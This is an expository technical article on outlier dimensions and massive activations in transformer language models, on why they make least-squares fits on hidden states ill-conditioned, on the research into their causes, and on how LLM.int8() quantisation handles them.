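# Outlier dimensions in transformer activations and why they make linear regression ill-conditioned

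## Hidden states, least squares and the condition number

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the token's hidden state. In many trained transformers, a few positions in that list, called outlier dimensions, hold values far larger than all the others. A linear regression that uses hidden states as input then has columns of very unequal size, which tends to make it ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data or in the computer's arithmetic can cause large errors in the fitted coefficients.

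### The residual stream

A hidden state is a vector of d numbers, and each of the d positions is a coordinate, or dimension. A model's designers choose d, which is normally the same in every layer. It ranges from hundreds in small models up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of d numbers that the model looks up for that token. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention sub-layer brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Each part computes d new numbers from the current hidden state and adds them to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update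 of a whole layer as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ computes. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all the layer outputs so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to it persists unless a later layer actively removes it. So if an early layer puts a very large number into one coordinate, that number will usually still be there many layers later.

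Some 2026 models replace the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream several times wider than d, which a learned matrix mixes from layer to layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a stream with four branches and a gate that controls how each sub-layer reads them. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) starts from a design in which each sub-layer receives a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs. The input of a DeepSeek-V4 layer is still a single vector of d numbers, so we can still record it and regress on it.

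Layers do not use the hidden state raw. They normalise it first, in one of two common ways. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2},$$

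with $\gamma$ a vector of learned gains, one per coordinate. Multiplying x by any positive number leaves the result unchanged, as *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) notes. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the simpler implementation as one reason why RMSNorm became a common default in large language models.

The placement of the normalisation matters more here than its type. In the equations that *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives for its models, each sub-layer normalises its own copy of the input and adds its output to the untouched original:

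$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = \hat h_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\hat h_\ell)).$$

This is the pre-norm arrangement, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls the current standard. The original transformer normalised after the addition, which made training unstable. Not all recent models follow the standard. Sebastian Raschka mentions OLMo 2, whose placement is closer to the original, and Gemma 3, which normalises both before and after each sub-layer.

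In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the residual stream between layers, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) cites work showing that it can grow in magnitude with depth. Someone who records the stream for a regression gets those raw magnitudes. Recording the normalised copy would not by itself remove the imbalance between coordinates, because RMSNorm divides all d coordinates of a token by the same number. A coordinate 100 times the size of its neighbours stays 100 times their size unless the learned gains change the ratio.

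### The activation matrix and the least-squares problem

To fit anything to hidden states, a researcher runs the model on a collection of texts and records the hidden state at one chosen layer for each of n tokens. These vectors are the rows of the n × d activation matrix X. Each column holds the values of one coordinate across all the tokens.

Statisticians often call such a column a feature. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), for example, call the pixels of an image features in *Mathematics of Data Science*. The phrase "outlier feature", common in older work on large activations, also uses this sense and refers to one raw coordinate of the hidden state. Interpretability researchers instead use "feature" for a direction in the space of hidden states that the model has learned and that ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. Such a direction need not line up with any coordinate.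 Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Every operation that reads from or writes to the stream goes through a matrix of learned weights, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and have a model that computes the same function with different coordinates. On that view, a feature should contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude to each coordinate, which is 1/64 when d is 4,096. An outlier feature is concentrated in one coordinate, which is the opposite of what one would expect of a feature in this second sense.

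The regression also needs targets. Let Y be a matrix with the same n rows and k columns, where each row holds the k quantities to predict for that token. Least squares chooses the d-by-k matrix of coefficients W that minimises the sum of all the squared errors:

$$\min_W \; \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2 .$$

At the minimum no small change to W can reduce the error. This requires the errors to be orthogonal to every column of X, since otherwise a little more or less of some column would improve the fit. In symbols, $X^\top (XW - Y) = 0$. Rearranging gives the normal equations and their solution:

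$$X^\top X\, W = X^\top Y, \qquad W = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y .$$

The inverse exists only if no column of X is an exact linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many tokens as coordinates. Otherwise infinitely many W fit equally well, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm.

### Variance in two coordinates

Dividing the d-by-d matrix $X^\top X$ by n gives the second-moment matrix, the average of $xx^\top$ over the tokens. The covariance matrix is the same average after subtracting each coordinate's mean. (Statisticians often divide by n − 1, which makes no practical difference for large n.) The two matrices can differ greatly. For example, a coordinate with mean 50 and variance 1 has a diagonal entry of 1 in the covariance matrix and 2,501 in the second-moment matrix.

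Eigenvalues are easiest to picture with only two coordinates. Call them a and b, and suppose each has mean 0 and variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. If one plots every token as a point, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, the cloud is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal where a equals b. The covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix lie along the long and short axes of the ellipse. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its axis, which is 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it. The long axis is the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance. Its share of the total variance, w₁, is 1.9 out of 2, or 95%.

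The singular values of X are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, just as a standard deviation is the square root of a variance. For a and b they are $\sqrt{1.9n}$ and $\sqrt{0.1n}$, so they measure the length and width of the cloud, multiplied by the square root of the number of tokens.

With singular values one can write the least-squares solution without any matrix inverse. Bandeira and colleagues give it, for a single target column y, as

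$$w = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,(u_i^\top y)\, v_i .$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of the i-th axis of the cloud, $\sigma_i$ is its singular value, and $u_i$ lists the tokens' positions along that axis, rescaled to unit length. For each axis, the formula measures how strongly the target varies with position along that axis, then divides by the singular value. Along axes where the cloud is thin, the singular value is small, so dividing by it enlarges any error in the measurement.

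### The condition number

The condition number of X, written κ(X), is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. For the covariance or the second-moment matrix it is the largest eigenvalue over the smallest. With a and b, X has a condition number of $\sqrt{19}$, about 4.4, and the covariance has one of 19. The relation is general: the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ are the squares of the singular values of X, so their ratio is the square of the ratio, and

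$$\kappa(X^\top X) = \kappa(X)^2 .$$

Forming $X^\top X$ can therefore reduce numerical accuracy. Bandeira and colleagues consider this a major concern unless κ(X) is small. They prefer methods that work on X directly, especially the QR factorisation, which splits X into a matrix with orthonormal columns and a triangular matrix.

The name comes from an error bound. Write the normal equations for one target as $Gw = z$, with $G = X^\top X$ and $z = X^\top y$, and suppose that z carries a small error δz. The solution then shifts by $\delta w = G^{-1}\delta z$, and the inverse can stretch a vector by at most one over the smallest eigenvalue of G. Meanwhile z, being G times w, can be at most the largest eigenvalue times as long as w. Putting the two together,

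$$\frac{\lVert \delta w \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert} \;\le\; \kappa(G)\, \frac{\lVert \delta z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

A relative error in the input can produce a relative error in the coefficients up to κ(G) times as large. Nearly the same bound holds for small errors in G itself.

The coordinates a and b give an example that reaches the bound. Let G be their covariance matrix and let z be (1.9, 1.9), so that the exact solution is w = (1, 1). Changing z to (1.91, 1.89), an error of about half a percent, moves the solution to (1.1, 0.9), an error of 10%, or 19 times as much. The amplification depends on the direction of the error. If z had moved to (1.91, 1.91), along the long axis, the coefficients would also have changed by about half a percent. A high condition number therefore means that a fit can be very sensitive to errors, but a particular error may not be amplified.

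In this example, the predictions are also less wrong than the coefficients. The wrong coefficients give 1.1a + 0.9b instead of a + b. The difference, 0.1(a − b), is typically only about 2.3% of the size of the prediction, because a and b nearly always move together. Whether ill-conditioning matters therefore depends partly on whether one wants to interpret the coefficients or only use the predictions, and on whether new data have the same correlations as the old.

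Multiplying a single column of X by a large constant generally changes the condition number, which is how a few oversized coordinates can affect it so much. Multiplying all of X by the same nonzero constant or rotating the coordinates does not change it.

### What people fit to activations

The most common fit is the linear probe, a linear regression or linear classifier that predicts some property of the input from the hidden states at one layer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, the property is whether a user's request is harmful. Many probes of this kind minimise a classification loss instead of squared error, but their input is the same matrix X. Probes were first used as a diagnostic, to find out what information a network holds at which layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces their later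 use as safety monitors, which can detect deceptive intent or high-stakes conversations, often earlier and with less compute than a classifier that reads the text. If a probe does not work on a new model, its owner has to collect labelled prompts, record the new model's activations and fit the probe again.

Other researchers fit maps from one layer to another. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues has one affine map per layer, a d-by-d matrix plus an offset, that converts the hidden state into the form the final layer expects. The model's own output matrix then turns the result into a prediction of the next token, showing how the prediction develops with depth. Belrose and colleagues trained these maps by gradient descent to match the final layer's output probabilities. A plain least-squares version would use the final layer's hidden states as Y, so outlier dimensions could appear in the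 targets as well as the inputs. Model stitching uses similar maps to join the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another.

Model compression leads to the same equations. Much of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying activations $X$ by a fixed weight matrix $W$. To replace $W$ with a compressed matrix $\hat W$, an engineer can record $X$ at the input of one layer, look for the $\hat W$ that keeps $\lVert XW - X\hat W \rVert_F^2$ small, and then go on to the next layer. This is least squares with the layer's original output $XW$ as the target and a constraint on $\hat W$, for example that most of its entries be zero.

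Quantisation imposes another such restriction by storing a network's numbers in fewer bits, say 8 or 4 instead of 16. Rounding each number to the nearest value on a coarse grid saves memory and can speed up the arithmetic, but it introduces an error in every number. Engineers apply quantisation to weights, activations or both. *DeepSeek-V4*, for instance, reports 4-bit weights for the model's experts, the specialised sub-networks among which it routes each token. The developers simulated the rounding late in training so that the model could adapt to it.

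## What the outlier dimensions look like and where they come from

In transformers, the same few coordinates of the hidden state hold values that can be thousands of times larger than the rest, whatever the input text. Some of these outlier dimensions are large at many or most tokens. Others have enormous values, known as massive activations, at only one or a few tokens, usually including the first, and ordinary values everywhere else. Such large values make rounding to a coarse grid inaccurate, because the grid has to stretch to cover them and leaves only a few steps for the ordinary values.

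### Large at most tokens, or enormous at a few

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, introduced the name "massive activation" and the usual test for it. An activation is a single number, the value of one coordinate at one token. It counts as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and also at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in that layer, over all tokens and coordinates together. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, take the median within the same token instead:

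$$|x_i| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|x_i|}{\mathrm{median}_{j}\,|x_j|} > 1000,$$

where x is the hidden state of that one token.

LLaMA2-7B is the standard example. For a short sentence, the hidden states at one middle layer contain about 40,000 numbers, and Sun and colleagues (2024) found at most four massive activations among them. The largest was about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median magnitude of 0.2. They all occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had them. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appeared at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". In the two LLaMA models, the massive activations emerge within a single early layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last few layers.

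The best-known criterion for coordinates that are large at many tokens comes from LLM.int8(), a quantisation method. A coordinate meets it if, on more than 90 of 100 texts, its absolute value is above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers. By this criterion, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of them held massive activations.

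The same coordinate can follow both patterns. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) plotted the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium and found that certain coordinates stand out at every token position and have their most extreme values at the first token.

### BERT and the first ablations

Researchers first noticed outlier dimensions because deleting them damaged the model. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, normally tolerates the removal of 30 to 40% of its parameters, but *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found that deleting outlier dimensions is an exception. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti et al., 2022) replicated this result by setting to zero the LayerNorm gain and shift of coordinates 308 and 381 in each of BERT's 12 layers. This changes only 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters and has the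 same effect as zeroing those two coordinates in every layer's output. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while deleting two random coordinates did not change it.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that a BERT model recovers fully from losing its outlier dimensions if they are deleted before it is fine-tuned for the task. The model can therefore learn the task without them, but if they are present during fine-tuning, it comes to depend on them, and deleting them afterward damages it.

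In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel described "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, and researchers often use it to measure how close two words are in meaning. Suppose two hidden states have 1,000 ordinary coordinates with unrelated values of plus or minus 1, and both have the value 100 in one outlier dimension. The outlier dimension adds 10,000 to the dot product, while the others together add or subtract only about 30, so the cosine is about 0.91.

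*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) reports that Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that these coordinates contribute little to the model's decisions and that removing them brings similarity scores closer to human judgements. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the BERT result, and most later ablations support Kovaleva and colleagues.

### How large the peaks are in recent models

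Most of this early work covered only a few models. For their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of mathematics, code, web pages and other material. They recorded the largest absolute value at several places in each model, including the embeddings, the hidden states after each layer, and the attention and MLP outputs. To check that the peaks did not depend on single unusual texts, they repeated the scan for four models on random subsets of the texts. The peaks varied by at most about 10% across subsets of 1,000 texts.

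The peaks ranged from a little over 100 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Larger models usually had larger peaks within a family, but size was a poor predictor across families. At similar sizes, peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. They also rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Mixture-of-experts models (the design that DeepSeek-V4 also uses) had much lower peaks than ordinary models. A mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model peaked at 1,512, compared with 35,328 for an ordinary Qwen3 model of similar total size. In a Qwen3.5 pair, the ordinary model's peak was 14 times as high. These are only two pairs, and the models in each may also have been trained differently.

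The survey reports that 20 of the 24 models pass the test for massive activations, though the exact count depends on how the test is applied. By the survey's own figures, two of the 20 fall short, because the peak is only about 59 times the median within its token in Gemma-2-2B and about 740 times in Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite a peak of 7,968, because the median within the peak token is 13.9. But 90% of all the values in that layer are below 1.4, so it would pass the original version of the test. Either way, most recent open models have massive activations.

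In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream, where people usually record activations for a probe or a layer-to-layer map.

### Token frequency

One early explanation for the outliers is that some tokens are far more common than others in the training text. Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT on Wikipedia text and compared the size of coordinates 308 and 381 at each token with how often that token occurs in BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for randomly chosen coordinates. For coordinate 381, it was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where deleting the coordinate also did the most harm. They found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens.

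Frequency explains massive activations less well, because they depend much more on a word's position than on which word it is. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every word in the vocabulary in the first position of a text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the words produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions.

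Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, fed random noise to a trained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The model still produced values above 1,000, whereas an untrained copy stayed below 10 on real text. They conclude that extreme outliers do not depend on the data, but the experiment shows only that the trained weights produce them even when the input is not text. Those weights still came from training on text with very uneven word frequencies.

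### The optimiser

Elhage and colleagues looked for whatever makes the outliers line up with single coordinates, which their rotation argument gives no reason to expect. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which for the d values of one token is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\mathrm{E}\left[(x-\mu)^2\right]^2}.$$

The kurtosis of an activation vector's coordinates is 3 if they follow a normal distribution and about d, the number of dimensions, if one coordinate is much larger than the rest. In one 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280, and its kurtosis was far above 3. After a random rotation of the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

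"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" tested possible causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike left the heavy tails in place. Rotating all the weights of a trained model hardly changed its loss, so floating-point rounding was an unlikely cause. The paper also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed just as well, and kurtosis in their residual stream was about 3, but outliers now appeared inside the layers, in the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Giving every read from and write to the residual stream its own rotation nearly eliminated those outliers too.

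That left Adam, the standard optimiser for training transformers, as the main suspect. Adam updates each weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $m_i$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $v_i$ a running average of the squared gradient, η the step size and ε a tiny constant. Because each weight has its own divisor, the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Plain gradient descent has no such divisor and treats all rotations alike. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, since they had not trained models with another optimiser.

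Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on the same text with different optimisers. Activation kurtosis was about 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which keeps Adam's division but not its averaging) and 3 with plain gradient descent. The model trained with plain gradient descent also learned most slowly and predicted worst, so this comparison alone could reflect poor training. They therefore built OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's averaging and division to a rotated copy of the gradient. Models trained with it had no outlier dimensions and performed as well as those trained with Adam. The largest reported run of this kind is by Park and colleagues (2025). According to McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, they replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring individual coordinates, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on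 a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

### Unused attention

Another explanation involves the softmax function, which turns each attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1. A head must therefore assign all of its weight even when no token is relevant. Most of it often goes to the first token, the only one that every later token can attend to, and a token that collects weight like this is called an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023, as summarised by Liang and colleagues) proposed that heads learn to do nothing by putting their weight on such tokens, and that the extreme scores this requires can only come from very large values in the previous layer.

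Sun and colleagues (2024) found a close link between the two effects. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear in layer 2, and from layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Setting the four values to zero at layer 2 cut the model's accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37% and made its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, infinite. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left both measures unchanged. The values therefore work like a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. Models trained with extra learned vectors in each attention layer to supply this constant developed no massive activations.

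Sinks and large activations can nevertheless occur separately. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights could sum to less than 1. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, but the outlier dimensions remained. Sun and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and changed one design choice at a time:

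| Model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each sub-layer | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Same, with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are. In these runs the peaks fell by a factor of 7 to 41, while sinks stayed common and perplexity did not get worse.

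Attention still influences where spikes form. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which only a few layers use ordinary softmax attention and the rest use linear attention, which takes less computation. The spikes peaked in the layer just before each softmax layer in at least 99% of cases. In models trained with the softmax layer at a different depth, the spike moved with it. Adding a gate that can reduce the attention output made the spikes much smaller but did not remove them. This account therefore fits massive activations well, but Kaul and colleagues themselves note that it does not explain coordinates that are large at every token.

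If massive activations serve a purpose, they should return when the architecture is designed to prevent them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested this by splitting the residual stream into a scratch channel, which layers could write to and erase from, and a protected channel, which alone fed the model's output. Outliers still formed in the protected channel, on the same coordinate as in the scratch channel. In the 290-million-parameter models, the largest coordinate there was 7 times the median, against 28 times in a standard model, but it was much more concentrated on the first token. A penalty on writing to the protected channel made it more concentrated still. Vemula trained only one model per design. All of them used the same optimiser, which could have caused the outliers even if the model doesn't need them. The activations don't need to be so large,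 though. Liang and colleagues added a penalty on large activations to the training loss, which kept the peaks of GPT-2 models at 20 or below without hurting perplexity.

### The layers that write the spike

The MLP of one early layer usually produces the jump. In current models it typically computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\right),$$

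where h is the normalised hidden state of one token and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. The formula multiplies two quantities that both grow with h, so the output can grow with the square of the input.

For Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced SiLU with the identity, which is a close approximation for the tokens that spike there. The output in coordinate k then becomes

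$$h^\top S_k h \;\approx\; \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2 .$$

Here $S_k$ is a matrix built from the weights, and $\lambda_k$ is its one dominant eigenvalue, with eigenvector $s$. The coordinates that spike share nearly the same $s$, so a token whose hidden state points along $s$ gets huge values in all of them, in nearly fixed proportions. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers act on it as a fixed linear map that turns its hidden state toward $s$, whatever the word is. Near the end of the network, another layer adds values of the same size with the opposite sign, cancelling the spike.

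Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. They found that the identity approximation held roughly in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the spike to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which has a value of about 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate there is below 2. When they fed the MLP random vectors with the largest value moved into coordinate 894, massive activations appeared. Moving it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not produce them. When the value in coordinate 894 is large, nearly all of the output comes from one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and that column has the shape of the spike. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input along one particular direction, but they differ on whether that direction is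 a single coordinate.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced the jump to a single layer in models from several families. In Qwen3-4B, the learned gains of the normalisation just before the MLP make the first token stand out, and the MLP then amplifies it by a factor of hundreds or more.

These results explain how a trained model produces the spike, but not why training leads to such weights. Large activations can also form without this kind of MLP. When Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a plain linear layer or with more attention, activations still reached peaks of 600 to 700, building up gradually over many layers.

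### Weight decay and chance

Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, strongly affects the size of the peaks. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues (2026), the largest activation was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it.

McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint of a 51-million-parameter model from when the outliers were close to their largest, then continued training with and without weight decay. The median activation size fell with decay and kept growing without it, while the single largest activation was noisier. In a separate set of runs with different amounts of decay, the outliers' peak size was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where λ is the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak.

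In their measurements on Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from throughout training, the raw gradients on the weights that write the large coordinates were about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, but they were strong enough after Adam's division. This suggests that Adam sustains the large coordinates and weight decay limits how far they grow.

Which coordinates become outliers seems to be random. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, identical except for the random seed, had no coordinate in common among their top three at the sink token. A list of one model's outlier dimensions is therefore useless for a copy retrained with a different seed, even on the same data.

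### Information in the outliers

The evidence is mixed on whether outlier dimensions carry useful information, so deleting them before fitting a model may discard some. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks and defined an outlier dimension as one whose variance is at least five times the average over all coordinates. They then classified each text using only the coordinate with the highest variance, by whether its value was above or below a threshold. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, this gave 91.69% accuracy in GPT-2, against 91.77% for the full model. In BERT it gave 77.58% against 91.86%, and in RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, 63.85% against 94.35%. On another task, using only the fifth-largest outlier in BERT was nearly as accurate as using the full model.

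This result shows that an outlier dimension can encode the answer to a task after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show the same for a model that has only been pre-trained. Fine-tuning trained the models to separate these two classes, and in GPT-2 it also increased the variance of the existing outliers.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models that had not been fine-tuned. They looked for coordinates whose median value over 50,000 texts was among the top 1% of all values in that layer, and found between 4 and 38 per model. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. Setting them to zero lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates lowered it by at most 0.1 points.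 When only its 36 outliers were kept, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for about 30% of the texts and was right 4.7% of the time. In most of the models, the last-layer outliers raise the probability of common words, which is a sensible default when the context gives little guidance.

Three of the eight models deviated. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, deleting the outliers made almost no difference. BERT seems to work the other way round, since Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicted common words more often after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and in how the outliers were chosen may explain the disagreement.

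Massive activations in the middle layers carry little information about the text, since LLaMA2-7B performs just as well when they are fixed at their averages. Shi and colleagues found that once the first token's activations spike, its hidden state is nearly the same for every input.

### Three properties that matter for a regression

Each outlier lines up with a single coordinate and makes one column of the activation matrix X much larger than its neighbours, so one can find it by checking the columns one at a time. A large direction can also be spread over many columns, and this check would miss it. For example, a random rotation lowers the kurtosis to 3 but leaves the singular values of X unchanged. The low kurtosis of a model trained with OrthoAdam therefore means that no single column stands out, but X may still be ill-conditioned.

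Much of an outlier's size is also constant. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation at the first token averages 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. If X contains only first tokens, subtracting each column's mean removes most of this size. The remaining standard deviation is still more than 200 times that of an ordinary activation, which is about 0.3 to 0.6. The last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied have medians far from zero, so part of their size is also a constant offset.

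Massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Suppose X has one row for every token of many texts, each 4,096 tokens long, and one coordinate is 2,557 at the first token of each text and close to zero elsewhere. That column's mean is only 0.6, so subtracting it changes almost nothing, but its variance is about 1,600, nearly all from one row in 4,096. Leaving out those few rows gives the column an ordinary variance. This does not work for a coordinate that is large at most tokens.

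## How LLM.int8() found the outliers and worked around them

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits usually does little harm, but outlier dimensions make rounding its activations much more damaging. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured the outliers in ten language models, found that the models fail without them, and built a method that multiplies the outlier columns separately in 16 bits.

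### Rounding with one scale

The simplest scheme, absmax quantisation, maps the largest absolute value in a matrix to 127 and spaces the other levels evenly:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |x|}{127}, \qquad x \;\to\; \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}(x/\Delta).$$

If the largest absolute value is 3, the step Δ is about 0.024 and rounding changes no value by more than 0.012. If one coordinate has the value 60, the step becomes 60/127, about 0.47, and every value with magnitude below about 0.24 rounds to zero.

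In a blog post about the paper, Dettmers works through a similar example with ten values, one of which is −67. Without the −67, seven of the other nine values come back correct to two decimals and two are off by 0.01. With it, −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 all become zero, while −0.38, −0.28 and −0.29 all become −0.53.

A finer scheme gives each row of the matrix, meaning each token, its own scale. A massive activation then spoils the rounding of its own token only. This does little about a coordinate that is large at most tokens, because nearly every row then contains a large value. A separate scale for each column would solve the problem. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared the options on OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter open model. Average accuracy on four tests was 69.5% in 16 bits, 33.1% with a single 8-bit scale, 32.9% with one scale per token and 69.4% with one per column.

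The trouble is that fast integer hardware cannot apply column scales. Each entry of the product XW is a sum over the coordinates k, and if row i of X has scale $r_i$ and column j of W has scale $c_j$, then

$$\sum_k x_{ik} w_{kj} \;\approx\; r_i\, c_j \sum_k \bar x_{ik}\, \bar w_{kj},$$

where the bars mark 8-bit integers. The hardware computes the sum in integers and rescales once at the end. A scale for each column of X would depend on k, so it would have to stay inside the sum.

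Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, had already found the problem in BERT. Rounding only the weights to 8 bits left its average score on a suite of language tests at about 83, while rounding the activations as well cut it to 71. Most of the loss came from the residual stream. With all the activations in 8 bits, accuracy on MNLI was 42.7%, and keeping only the residual sum after each MLP in full precision raised it to 82.6%.

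### Counting the outliers

Dettmers and colleagues call a dimension an outlier if its values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of positions. Ordinary coordinates usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. They chose 6 because perplexity stopped getting worse once their method treated every value that large as an outlier, and they set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model had only one outlier dimension. Sun and colleagues later applied the same criterion to LLaMA2.

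LLM.int8() took these measurements at the inputs of the attention projections and of the first MLP layer. GPT-style models normalise the hidden state before these layers, which is probably one reason the outliers are in the tens, whereas the largest values in a raw residual stream can be in the thousands.

LLM.int8() defines outliers using a fixed threshold of 6, and its analysis covered ten models: four versions of GPT-2, five models trained with Meta's fairseq software, and GPT-J. In their survey of recent open models, Chen and colleagues mistakenly describe the definition as a "six sigma" rule and the models as OPT and BLOOM. Bondarenko and colleagues used the six-sigma rule, which marks values more than six standard deviations from the mean of the activations, for BERT in 2021.

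The two rules can disagree, because outliers inflate the standard deviation. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, of which six have the value 60 and the rest have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the whole vector is then about 2.35, so the six-sigma cutoff is about 14. Another coordinate with the value 10 would count as an outlier under the fixed threshold but not under the six-sigma rule.

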